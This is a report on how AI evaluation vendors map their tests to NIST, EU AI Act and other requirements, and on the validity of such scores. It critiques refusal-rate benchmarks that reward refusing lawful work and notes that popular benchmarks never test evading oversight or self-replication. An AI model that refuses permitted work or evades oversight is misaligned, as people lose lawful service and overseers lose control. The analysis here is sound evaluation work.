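Even an accurate citation of the AI RMF has limits, which NIST acknowledges. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves evaluations of whether the framework works, including whether it makes AI systems more trustworthy, to "future NIST activities". In the meantime, NIST encourages organisations to check periodically whether the framework has improved their own risk management. It also lists benefits that users can expect, such as clearer documentation and better decisions about whether to deploy a system, but a vendor can't cite these expectations as findings.

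The text of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is also about to change. According to the framework's introduction, the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Version 1.0 has a category on workforce diversity (Govern 3) and an item on environmental impact (Measure 2.12). Mapping tables that link tests to such items may soon refer to text that no longer exists, though this would not make the tests any better or worse.

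Formal standards have a similar gap in their evidence. Lane found no shared method for measuring the impact of standards development, and proposes a starting point. Evaluators would write down how a standard is supposed to produce its benefits, take measurements before and after its introduction, and compare the affected group with one the standard did not reach. The comparison matters because AI changes so quickly that systems might improve without the standard. Lane offers this as an outline for discussion and warns that full evaluations can be expensive. Until someone carries them out, a buyer who hears that a tool follows a standard has little evidence that following it improves results, let alone that the tool's scores are valid.

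NIST says it does not certify information technology systems, products or modules. It does run several security validation programmes, which come closest to the certification buyers imagine. A vendor pays a private laboratory to test its product, and NIST accredits the laboratory and reviews the results. A product that passes receives a validation certificate and a place on a public list. These programmes cover products such as cryptographic modules and identity cards. A vendor of an AI evaluation tool might hold a genuine certificate for the encryption in its software, but that certificate would not be evidence that the tool's fairness scores are valid.

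Even so, loose wording is common. Persona, an identity verification company, says in its glossary that "NIST certification" means a product "has been tested and aligns with" NIST standards, but doesn't say who does the testing. Shufti Pro, another identity verification company, uses "NIST CSF certification" for outside audits against the Cybersecurity Framework, though it acknowledges that NIST doesn't certify or endorse the results. Such an audit may be worth having, but the organization to check is the auditor rather than NIST.

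Software makers who contribute to NIST's collection of security checklists may display the programme's logo, but NIST says the logo "does not convey NIST endorsement or support" of the checklist or the product.

### Clearview and the "ACLU methodology"

In October 2019, *Accuracy Test Report* (Lippman, Cassimatis and Renn, 2019) rated Clearview's software 100 per cent accurate. The company included the report in a pitch to the police in North Miami, and later in a reply to Senator Edward Markey. A former chief judge of New York State, an AI researcher and an urban policy analyst wrote it, and they said they had used "the same basic methodology" as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Because the ACLU is a civil rights group known for opposing police use of face recognition, borrowing its method was nearly as persuasive as having its praise.

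In July 2018 the ACLU tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, by searching for all 535 members of Congress in a database of 25,000 arrest photographs. The members were not supposed to be in the database, so any match was an error. Rekognition returned 28 wrong matches, disproportionately of people of colour. Lippman and colleagues objected that the ACLU had left the software at its default confidence setting of 80 per cent, although Amazon recommended 95 per cent for police work. That is a reasonable criticism of the figure of 28, but it doesn't affect what the test measured.

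Clearview's panel searched for the same 535 members of Congress plus 299 state legislators from California and Texas. It used Clearview's own database, which then held 2.8 billion images from the public internet. The panel checked the top two results for each of the 834 legislators, either by eye or against the web page the photograph came from, and found that every result showed the right person.

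The two tests measure different errors. NIST defines a false positive as software matching photographs of two different people, and a false negative as software failing to match two photographs of the same person. The ACLU's test could detect only false positives, because the people it searched for weren't in the database. In Clearview's test, the database did contain photographs of the legislators, probably many of each, since legislators are among the most photographed people in the country. Haskins and Mac point out that it may even have contained the same pictures used for the search. In *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign Doesn’t Make Your Face Surveillance Product* (2020), the ACLU asked what happens when police search for someone whose photograph isn't in the database.

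An invented example shows why that matters. Police run 100 searches. In 60 of them the suspect is in the database, and the software finds the right person every time. In the other 40 the suspect is not in the database, and the software returns a stranger's name ten times. A test like Clearview's, which uses only people in the database, would give a score of 100 per cent, while a test like the ACLU's, which uses only people outside it, would give a false match rate of 25 per cent. Detectives get 70 names, and one in seven is a stranger's.

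Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, defended the test to Haskins and Mac by saying that a database over 100,000 times larger made it harder. A larger database does contain more lookalikes that could outrank the right person. But this made it harder to find someone who was in the database, and didn't answer the ACLU's question. Following the ACLU's method exactly wouldn't have supported the claim either, because software that never returned a match would pass the ACLU's test perfectly and still be useless. Liz O'Sullivan of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project told the reporters that the ACLU's study was good at exposing a deficiency but not sufficient to establish a product's accuracy.

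After the ACLU complained about the use of its name, Clearview removed the name from its website on 28 January 2020. The company kept the statement that "an independent panel of experts reviewed and certified Clearview for accuracy and reliability". By then its claim had moved up the table of wordings, from borrowing a method to claiming certification, though both claims relied on the same report.

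Clearview later got better evidence. In October 2021 it entered NIST's one-to-one test, in which an algorithm decides whether two photographs show the same person, and did well. Clearview AI (2021) announced in a press release that the results "verify the accuracy and reliability" of its platform. But one-to-one matching is for tasks such as unlocking a phone. According to the summary in the University of Notre Dame's *Clearview AI finally takes part in a federal accuracy test*, police use is closer to one-to-many search, which that test did not include.

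The company entered the one-to-many test the following month. It placed among the top ten of nearly 100 vendors, according to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *Clearview's Facial Recognition AI One Of The Best In The Business* (2021). Biometric Update's *Clearview joins leaders in NIST face biometrics accuracy testing* adds that Clearview placed second in one category of visa photographs and in the top ten in all three mugshot categories. These results are real evidence that Clearview had a good algorithm, and they came from a body that had examined the algorithm.

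NIST also reports the two errors together, which the 2019 panel did not. In its report card for a later Clearview algorithm, NIST used a collection of 1.6 million people and a setting at which 0.3 per cent of searches for people not in the collection return a false match. At that setting, the algorithm missed 0.64 per cent of the people who were in the collection in one visa category and 6.6 per cent in another. The miss rate varied tenfold with the type of photograph, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

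The test left out a good deal. NIST runs algorithms on its own sets of photographs, and its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* described the entries in an earlier round as prototypes from suppliers' research laboratories. NIST did not test Clearview's database, which held more than 10 billion images by late 2021, over 6,000 times the size of the collection on the report card. If every added photograph carried the same chance of a false match and the setting stayed the same, the expected number of false matches per search would rise from 0.003 to about 19. In practice a company would choose a stricter setting and miss more of the people it was looking for. We can't tell from NIST's figures which setting Clearview chose, or how often a detective accepted a wrong suggestion. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* concludes more generally that no single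 test settles how well face recognition performs.

### IntelliVision and the missing evidence

A public test can also expose a false claim. IntelliVision sold face recognition software for home security systems. It advertised that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias", was trained on millions of faces, and protected against anyone holding a photograph up to the camera. In December 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, brought a complaint alleging that these claims were false, misleading or unsupported. The agency alleged that the company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and used technology to create variants of those images.

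Any customer could have checked the accuracy claim, because NIST publishes its rankings on its website. Ferguson (2024) wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that IntelliVision's software was not among the hundred best algorithms NIST had tested. NIST has ranked several hundred algorithms in some categories, so the software could still have been good enough for a front door, but the claim that its accuracy was "one of the highest" was untrue.

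The claim about bias was harder to judge because IntelliVision never defined "unbiased". Its software had substantially different rates of false positives and false negatives across sex and racial groups. Ferguson declined to say that equal error rates are the only meaning of the word, and mentioned other possible definitions, such as the developers' intentions. But Ferguson argued that a company that leaves the word undefined must have evidence for every meaning a reasonable consumer might give it, including equal error rates, which IntelliVision's software did not have.

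The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The final order, which the commissioners approved 5–0, bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance across different groups. According to the FTC, it also bars any claim about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing to support it. A buyer can apply Ferguson's rule too, by asking the vendor to write down what it means by "aligned" or "fair" and, if the vendor won't, asking for evidence on every reasonable reading.

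## Second check: whether the tests match the requirements

A vendor that advertises a mapping should be able to provide the full table. Checking it takes patience but little technical knowledge. You open the cited document next to the tool's list of tests and ask, for each row, whether passing the test would show that somebody had met the requirement.

Whoever makes such a table has to split a document into separate requirements, decide what each one means for an AI system, choose tests for it, and set a rule for combining the results. They can make mistakes at every step. They may misquote a requirement or leave one out without saying so. A test may measure something other than what the requirement describes. Some requirements are duties of an organisation, such as keeping records, and prompting a model can't show whether the organisation carries them out. One test can also appear under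 many requirements, so that a single result counts many times in the total.

### From a word to a test

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe how to match tests to requirements well. They argue that AI evaluators should learn from the methods of social scientists, who have spent decades measuring things nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or media bias.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and everything anyone might mean by "demeaning". The evaluators turn it into a systematised concept, meaning an explicit definition, by choosing particular groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then list patterns of language that researchers associate with demeaning text, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease, and decide how to combine the counts. After that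 they build the instrument, which might consist of written guidelines and trained annotators. The annotators apply it to a sample of the model's answers to produce measurements. People can object at any level. For example, a colleague might notice that the list of patterns misses common slurs, which is a fault in the definition and not in the annotators' work.

Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets more people join the debate. A disability group, for example, can point out what a definition leaves out without reading any code. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, an earlier version of the same argument, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) observed that machine learning evaluators often appear to skip the definition and go straight to building the instrument.

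For the bank that wants to know whether a model treats job applicants equally, the sequence might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | "Fairness and bias", as in NIST's Measure 2.11 |
| Systematised concept | Equally qualified applicants get interview recommendations at the same rate, whichever ethnic group their names suggest |
| Instrument | 100 CVs, a copy of each under a different name, one fixed prompt, and a rule for reading each answer as yes or no |
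| Measurements | 60 interviews for the originals and 40 for the copies, a gap of 20 percentage points |

Anyone can dispute the second row. For example, it leaves out disability and age, so the bank may decide that it needs more definitions and tests. A mapping that skips the second row gives the bank nothing to dispute.

### Promptfoo and NIST's Measure function

Promptfoo is a tool for automated red-teaming. Its documentation page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* lists the tests the tool runs for each item in the framework's Measure function. Promptfoo deserves credit for publishing this list, which makes the comparison below possible. The page is undated, so the table follows its wording as of 26 July 2026. "Excessive agency" is a test of whether the AI takes unauthorised actions.

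| Item | What NIST asks for | What Promptfoo runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Choose metrics, starting with the biggest risks; document what you won't or can't measure | Excessive agency, misinformation |
| 1.2 | Keep checking that metrics and controls are appropriate | Excessive agency, misinformation |
| 1.3 | Involve independent assessors, or internal experts who weren't front-line developers | Not listed |
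| 2.1 | Document test sets, metrics and tools | Privacy leaks |
| 2.2 | Protect human subjects and study a representative group | Privacy leaks |
| 2.3 | Measure performance in conditions like those of deployment | Excessive agency |
| 2.4 | Monitor the system in production | Excessive agency, misinformation |
| 2.5 | Show that the system is valid and reliable; document where that stops holding | Excessive agency |
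| 2.6 | Evaluate safety, including whether the system can fail safely | Weapons, unsafe practices |
| 2.7 | Evaluate security and resilience | Cybercrime, code injection |
| 2.8 | Examine risks to do with transparency and accountability | Access control |
| 2.9 | Explain, validate and document the model | Excessive agency |
| 2.10 | Examine privacy risk | Privacy leaks |
| 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias | Hate, insults, harassment |
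| 2.12 | Assess environmental impact | None |
| 2.13 | Evaluate how effective the metrics and testing processes are | Excessive agency |
| 3.1 | Identify and track risks over time | Excessive agency, misinformation |
| 3.2 | Consider how to track risks that are hard to measure | Excessive agency, misinformation |
| 3.3 | Let users and affected communities report problems and appeal | Excessive agency, misinformation |
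| 4.1 | Tie measurement to the deployment setting, with advice from experts and users | Excessive agency, misinformation |
| 4.2 | Use expert input to check that the system works as intended | Excessive agency, misinformation |
| 4.3 | Identify improvements and declines from consultation and field data | Excessive agency, misinformation |

Some rows are reasonable. Attempts to make a system run hostile code are directly relevant to security (2.7), and attempts to extract personal data are relevant to privacy risk (2.10).

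Promptfoo quotes NIST correctly on fairness and bias, but it tests for hate, insults and harassment, which are forms of abuse. These tests could miss polite discrimination, as the bank's insult-counting test did.

Under Measure 2.1, an organisation should keep records of how it tests. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the framework's companion playbook, suggests data sheets for each dataset and "model cards" for each model. Promptfoo tests this item by trying to make the model leak personal information, but the result doesn't show whether the organisation keeps test records. Measure 2.2 has the same problem. Privacy has some connection to research on human subjects, but prompting a model cannot show whether the people in a study gave informed consent or were paid, which are among the playbook's suggestions.

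Promptfoo's rewording also changes the meaning of several items. Its 2.4 is about regular evaluation for safety risks, which is how NIST's 2.6 begins, while its 2.6 is about misuse and abuse. Its 2.8 covers "privacy and data protection practices", where NIST has transparency and accountability, and its 4.1 repeats the wording of its 3.3. The mistake in 2.8 leads to a misleading claim about EU law, because the page lists 2.8 and 2.10 as aligning with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. A compliance officer who relied on that claim would file evidence about data protection under a NIST item that doesn't mention it.

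Other changes remove duties that would have exposed gaps. Promptfoo's version of 1.1 drops the instruction to document the risks that an organisation won't or can't measure. Promptfoo also omits item 1.3, on independent assessors, without saying so. It may have left 1.3 out because no prompt can test it, but 2.1 has five tests even though no prompt can test that item either.

The change to 2.13, which covers how well an organisation's own metrics work, matters most to a buyer. Promptfoo rewords it as the effectiveness of "transparency methods and tools" and checks it with a test for excessive agency. A buyer who followed NIST's wording would have to ask what evidence supports Promptfoo's scores, but one who followed Promptfoo's would get a result for 2.13 without asking.

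Promptfoo does warn that 2.12, 3.3 and 4.3 need processes beyond automated testing, and that red-teaming should be one part of a wider programme covering all four of the framework's functions. (Measure, one of the four, contains 22 of the framework's 72 items.) But the page still assigns tests to 3.3 and 4.3, and it says that the full configuration "tests your AI system against all NIST AI RMF measurement criteria", which is wrong by the page's own account. The tests may well find real faults in a chatbot, and someone who wants to look for leaks or code injection can run them for that reason and ignore the report's NIST headings.

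### How one test can fill a scorecard

*AI Compliance & Risk Frameworks* is a guide to another testing product, DTX, written for security managers and others who don't write code. It doesn't name the company behind it. It states that the NIST framework has 23 "Measures", although NIST's Measure function has 22 items and the guide's own table lists 21.

The table closely resembles Promptfoo's, which also omits 1.3, leaves 2.12 without tests, and uses data-leak tests to check the documentation of test tools. The main difference is that four rows lack the misinformation test. Either one product adapted the other's mapping or both used a common source, though the guide doesn't give the mapping's source. A buyer who sees the two tools agree should therefore not count them as two independent opinions. Greenberg found the same problem in the medical literature, where many citations led back to a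 few papers.

Of the 21 requirements in the DTX table, 20 have tests. Sorting them by which tests they use leaves only seven different sets:

| Tests | Requirements | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency alone | 2.3, 2.5, 2.9, 2.13, 3.2, 3.3, 4.1, 4.3 | 8 |
| Excessive agency and misinformation | 1.1, 1.2, 2.4, 3.1, 4.2 | 5 |
| Leaks of personal data | 2.1, 2.2, 2.10 | 3 |
| Weapons and unsafe health practices | 2.6 | 1 |
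| Cybercrime and code injection | 2.7 | 1 |
| Access control | 2.8 | 1 |
| Harassment, discriminatory speech, insults | 2.11 | 1 |

The excessive agency test appears under 13 requirements and is the only test for eight of them. This matters because DTX reports an overall rating from 0 to 100 per cent for each framework. The guide doesn't give the formula, so suppose that the rating is the share of the 20 requirements a system passes, and that failing any test under a requirement means failing that requirement.

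System A's only fault is that it sometimes sends an email nobody asked it to send. Failing the excessive agency test makes it fail 13 of the 20 requirements, so it scores 35 per cent. System B never sends unrequested emails, but it explains how to make chemical weapons, helps with cybercrime, lets users into each other's accounts and writes hateful abuse. It fails four requirements and scores 80 per cent.

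If each of the seven sets counted once, System A would pass five and score 71 per cent, while System B would pass three and score 43 per cent. The ranking would reverse without any change to either system. Equal weighting doesn't give the true score either, because a sensible weighting would depend on how much harm each fault could do in the buyer's setting. The original weighting depends only on how many NIST items were matched to each set because no better test was found. It also encourages odd priorities, since the makers of System A would gain 65 points by repairing the email fault, while the makers of System B would gain only five by stopping its advice on chemical weapons.

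DTX's table for the EU AI Act departs further from its source. Article 5 of the Act bans certain practices, including most police use of live remote biometric identification, such as scanning the faces of a crowd in real time. DTX tests compliance with this ban using prompts that try to extract private data. But a chatbot's refusal to reveal customers' addresses doesn't show whether police are breaking the ban. DTX uses the same three tests for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, where biometric identification is legal under strict conditions, so it can't return different results for a banned practice and a permitted one.

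That list, Annex III, names areas such as education and employment. Using an AI system in one of these areas triggers duties set out in other articles. DTX reports a pass or fail for the annex, even though the annex itself contains no requirements to test against. Its employment tests check for imitation, exposure of personal data and overreliance, but not for discrimination. DTX does have tests for bias by age, disability, gender and race, which it lists under "Data & Model Poisoning" in its table for an OWASP list. A bank would learn more by asking for those tests by name than by selecting the NIST or EU framework from the menu.

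### COMPL-AI: from the EU AI Act to benchmarks

A more careful derivation includes each step and notes where it fails. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI tried this for the whole EU AI Act in *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024). They collected the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, labelled each requirement with the kind of system it applies to, and restated each as a property that researchers already study in language models. They grouped the resulting 18 technical requirements under the ethical principles in the Act's preamble, then looked for existing benchmarks to measure them.

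Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, and Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models. Guldimann and colleagues turned these into a requirement called "robustness and predictability". One of its tests gives a model a multiple-choice exam, repeats it with the questions misspelled, paraphrased or written in dialect, and measures how much the score changes. A lawyer can trace the test back to the articles and object to any step in between.

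They also separated several categories that Promptfoo combines. Toxic language is one category, bias covers stereotypes in what a model writes, and fairness covers discrimination in decisions about people. One fairness test checks whether the model's estimate of a person's income depends on that person's sex.

The separation matters because a buyer can't use a toxicity test that gives every model nearly the same score to find the one that discriminates least. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 12 models in the study scored between 0.96 and 0.99 for avoiding harmful and toxic content, but between 0.37 and 0.63 for fairness. Qwen1.5-72B had the lowest fairness score but scored 0.98 for avoiding harmful content. The scores come from different tests, so a point doesn't mean the same thing on both, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

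Guldimann and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for explainability or for corrigibility, meaning how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. They cite Article 7 as the source for corrigibility. That article lists factors for deciding whether a use belongs on the high-risk list, so a reader who checks the citation can question whether corrigibility is a requirement for models at all. The researchers' copyright test looks only for certain popular books, and their privacy test only for the details of some individuals. Nearly every model gets almost full marks on both, which they say makes these benchmarks "largely ineffective".

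Those marks still count toward the overall score, because COMPL-AI takes a simple average across five principles. GPT-4 Turbo's overall score is 0.84, but it would be 0.80 without the privacy and data principle, where the model got 1.00. Mistral-7B's score would fall from 0.72 to 0.66. So a well-documented derivation can still produce an overall score that overstates how well the models do, and readers should look at the separate results.

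COMPL-AI's makers say that it is not official auditing software and has no legal force, and that they can't translate its scores into conclusions about compliance until regulators settle concrete standards. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) describes the suite as having about 27 benchmarks, though the original study ran up to 23, and repeats the finding that no model was fully compliant. An outside description like this helps people find the tool, but it doesn't independently validate the scores.

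### AIR-Bench: from rules and policies to refusals

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a catalogue of risks that people extracted by hand from eight government regulations in the EU, the United States and China, and from 16 policies of nine AI companies. The catalogue has four levels, from four broad groups down to 314 specific risks. For each risk, language models drafted requests that a user with bad or risky intentions might make. Human experts corrected the drafts, usually over two or three rounds, until they had five to ten good ones. The team then added versions in unusual dialects and versions that claimed the backing of an authority. The finished benchmark has 5,694 prompts, about 18 for each risk.

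A judge model, GPT-4o, gives each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for something ambiguous and 0 for help with the request. The main result is the refusal rate, the percentage of answers that score 1. Among 22 models it ranged from 15 per cent for DBRX Instruct to 89 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet. To check the judge, five members of the team scored 1,716 answers. Their agreement with GPT-4o, corrected for chance, was 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the judge applies the scoring rule much as its designers would, but it isn't evidence that refusal is the right thing to count.

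The work covers the cited documents impressively well. Zeng and colleagues compared three other safety benchmarks with the 45 categories at the catalogue's third level, and the broadest covered 71 per cent of those categories. All three left out automated decision-making, which EU, US and Chinese rules address.

But refusing a request and complying with a law are different constructs. One example asks the model to decide on a $50,000 loan for a bank customer with a credit score of 720 and an income of $75,000. Under the general scoring rule, a model that decides gets 0, even if it adds an ethical disclaimer. The EU AI Act, however, allows AI credit scoring as a high-risk use with attached duties. A bank's lawful, well-supervised credit system would fail this item whenever it made a decision, while a model that refused every prompt in the benchmark would score 100 per cent. Zeng and colleagues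 acknowledge that complete refusal may not be ideal and that real systems may include human oversight, but their claim that the benchmark enables "direct assessment of AI models' adherence to specific regulatory frameworks" is still too strong. The refusal rate is better evidence for risks that nobody may lawfully assist with, such as building a weapon.

A benchmark tied to so many documents also goes out of date quickly. The main US source was President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. OpenAI also removed the category on military uses from its policy in January 2024, and Zeng and colleagues found that newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10 per cent of the requests in that category. Zeng and colleagues planned to update the benchmark regularly because these documents change. Someone who buys a tool that includes AIR-Bench should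 ask which edition of the catalogue it uses.

An outside paper, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), assessed AIR-Bench against a checklist of ten recommendations. It credits the benchmark for naming the regulations and policies, which lets readers see whose values define harm. It criticizes the benchmark for testing a model alone, with one message at a time, and for not discussing how a score translates into risk once people use the model. Because the paper reviews the benchmark's design, a study comparing refusal rates with harm in actual use would be stronger evidence for or against the benchmark.

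### What popular benchmarks leave out

The comparison can also start from existing tests and check which requirements they cover. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) does this for the code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. The code lists capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) that matter for large-scale risks. The team had a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities each one tests. Human experts had labelled 597 of the questions, and the judge's labels agreed well with theirs, at 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities after correction for chance.

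On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance, though one question could count under several categories. The whole collection had 31 questions on offensive cyber capabilities, five on autonomy and none on three capabilities connected with losing control of an AI system: evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, and carrying out AI research.

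The zeros are believable. Five of the six benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning or truthfulness, and the sixth tests social bias, so there is no reason to expect them to include questions about self-replication. A developer who offers high scores on these benchmarks as proof of compliance with the code has left whole risks untested. This part of the finding holds even if the judge got some labels wrong.

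The percentages are less reliable. About 83 per cent of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, because the judge counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Prandi and colleagues admit that this confuses not knowing an answer with making one up. The MMLU total of 115,700 also appears to include the dataset's practice and training questions, since models are normally scored on about 14,000. The judge also seems to have been plainly wrong to label 1,852 of the 2,500 academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a model's tendency to use its abilities harmfully. It labelled exactly the same number as tests of hallucination. The experts' sample included only 30 questions from that exam, too few to guard well against such an error.

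Prandi and colleagues then grouped the items into four large risks, using their own mapping because the code doesn't provide one. Under this mapping, "harmful manipulation" has 88.2 per cent coverage. Nearly all of that comes from questions about hallucination and bias, and only 642 questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive anyone. Even a study of gaps in coverage can therefore overstate coverage by counting loosely related tests under a heading such as "harmful manipulation".

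The choice of benchmarks also limits the conclusion. The team chose mainly benchmarks that five large AI developers cite publicly, and left out coding and mathematics tests. Their survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic use SecureBio, a specialised benchmark that isn't among the six. They also mention confidential evaluations by outside organisations such as METR and Apollo. So the study shows that six well-known public benchmarks don't test for loss of control, but other evaluations might.

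*Measurement Without Validity* dropped that qualification in 2026. It repeated the study's figures unchanged, but reported zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus". Prandi and colleagues had written "the entire benchmark corpus", by which they meant their six benchmarks.

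## Third check: what counts as evidence that a score is valid

Suppose the vendor replaces the insult-counting test with a fairness test in which a model assesses job applicants and a judge model grades each answer from 0 to 100. The new test is a sensible match for NIST's item on fairness and bias, but nobody yet knows whether models with high grades treat applicants more equally than models with low grades. Psychologists who built employment tests faced the same problem a century ago, and most of what testers now accept as evidence of validity came from their arguments about it.

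### From typing tests to constructs

At first, validating a test meant comparing its results with a criterion, which was some record of success in the job. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a manual from the 1920s, warned that test results "mean nothing in themselves" and needed this comparison. An employer might test 100 new typists, set the scores aside, and compare them six months later with each typist's output. Investigators usually summarize such a comparison with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means the two measures rise together at a constant rate, and 0 means they show no consistent tendency to rise or fall together.

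Studies like this take months, so many testers relied on how a test looked, which they called face validity. In 1947 the American psychologist Charles Mosier pointed out that they used the term for several different ideas. Some meant that a test should look relevant to the people taking it, which is a reasonable extra requirement once statistics support the test. Others meant that the items were a fair sample of what the test was meant to measure. A spelling test drawn at random from a list of words needs no further proof that it measures knowledge of that list. In the dangerous meaning, which Mosier called validity by assumption, the tester assumes that items predict job success because they look related to it. A prompt asking for help with a chemical weapon looks like a test of safety in the same way.

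Starting in 1938, buyers of commercial tests could consult the *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, in which Oscar Buros of Rutgers University published critical reviews by specialists. A reviewer could tell readers that a publisher had supplied no validity data.

A typing test can be checked against a criterion, but nobody keeps a record of how anxious a person really is. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that the tester write down a theory, which they called a nomological network, of how the construct relates to other qualities and to things people can observe, and then check its predictions. Scores on an anxiety test should rise before an operation and fall afterwards, and vocabulary should make little difference to them. If a prediction fails, the test may be bad, but the theory may also be wrong or the experiment badly run, so testers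 can rarely judge construct validity from a single number.

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a table of correlations for checking part of this evidence. They observed that two measures can agree merely because they use the same method. People's tendency to flatter themselves can affect two questionnaires in the same way, and a judge model's biases can affect both of the scores it produces. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring at least two constructs, each by at least two methods. Measures of the same construct by different methods should correlate well, which is convergent evidence. They should also correlate better than measures of different constructs do, which is discriminant evidence.

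In this invented example, a researcher measures the fairness and courtesy of 40 models in two ways. The vendor's judge model scores them on both traits. In a trial, staff compare the models' recommendations for paired CVs, and customers rate the models' manners. Higher scores mean fairer or more courteous behaviour.

| | Fairness, judge | Courtesy, judge | Fairness, trial | Courtesy, trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
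| Fairness, judge | 0.90 | | | |
| Courtesy, judge | 0.80 | 0.88 | | |
| Fairness, trial | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.85 | |
| Courtesy, trial | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The numbers on the diagonal are reliabilities, and the vendor's fairness grade has a high one, at 0.90. But the grade hardly correlates with fairness in the trial (0.15), and it correlates strongly with courtesy, whether the judge model grades it (0.80) or customers do (0.60). The most natural explanation is that the judge model gives higher grades for good manners on both measures. If the grade correlated at 0.60 with fairness in the trial and at 0.15 with customers' courtesy ratings, the vendor would have decent convergent evidence, though the 0.80 would still suggest that the judge model's grades don't separate the two qualities well.

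By the 1980s testers spoke of several separate "validities", and a publisher could report whichever was easiest to show. Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, argued that they all bear on a single judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions people base on a score. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) lists Messick's six aspects of this judgement: content, substantive (how test-takers arrive at their answers), structural, generalisability, external and consequential.

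The last of these started an argument that continues today. Suppose a mathematics test uses long, wordy questions, and a school sends recent immigrants to remedial classes because of their scores. Messick would count that harm as evidence against validity, because it happens when the test partly measures reading. If the harm followed from an accurate score, it would be a reason to change the policy instead. Critics such as James Popham agreed that consequences matter but wanted to keep them out of the definition of validity, because they feared confusing a question about measurement with one about policy.

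Messick's broad view left testers unsure where to begin validating a test and when to stop. Michael Kane, another measurement specialist, suggested treating validation as an argument. The tester states the conclusion, writes out every inference between the test-taker's answers and that conclusion, and looks for evidence about each one, starting with the most doubtful. A more ambitious conclusion needs more inferences, and therefore more evidence.

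### Does the attribute cause the score?

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that the field had misunderstood validity. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This makes validity a property of the test, whereas the *Standards* treat it as a property of an interpretation for a particular use. Correlation between the scores and the attribute isn't enough, since a bathroom scale doesn't measure height even though height and weight correlate.

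This definition is demanding for a word like "safety", since it isn't obvious that a chatbot has a single attribute of that name. But it leads to experiments that correlations can't replace. Su and Zhang audited AeroIntent, a benchmark on which software classifies the intent behind drone flights from short video clips. The benchmark reports a score of about 72 per cent. Su and Zhang trained their own classifiers on its data to test whether success depends on reading a drone's speed towards or away from the camera. Classifiers that used the appearance of the clips scored 0.66, while those that had only the moving outline box around the drone scored 0.41. These results fit the simpler explanation that the software recognises familiar flight programs and static visual cues.

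They acknowledge that their search for a speed signal could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so it could easily have missed a weaker one. They describe a better experiment but did not run it. It would change only the speed in a simulator and check whether the software's answers change. A vendor of a fairness test could do something similar by training a copy of a model to favour one ethnic group. If the copy's fairness score doesn't fall, the buyer has learned, at little expense, that the test can miss that kind of bias.

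### How American law came to ask for evidence

Until 1965 Duke Power, an electricity company, kept its Black employees in the lowest-paid department of a plant in North Carolina. On the day the job discrimination rules of the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company began requiring new applicants for the other departments to pass two commercial tests. The tests were the Wonderlic, a short test of general ability, and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of them would have failed.

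The Act allowed employers to use professionally developed ability tests, and these two were professionally developed. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this wasn't enough. The company's requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate, and it had never studied whether the requirements were related to performance in the jobs. Employees who had not met them were doing the work well. Duke Power lost because it could not show that the scores were related to the jobs, regardless of whether the Wonderlic was a good test of general ability.

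Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the employer had a study, but the Court rejected it. Four months before the trial, the company had hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study for plant officials to run on their own. It compared employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings. The results were inconsistent across jobs, nobody could tell what standards the supervisors had applied, and the study covered experienced workers in senior jobs although the company used the tests on newcomers. A vendor that validates a tool on last year's largest models and sells it for use on a small customer-service model has a problem similar to the last one.

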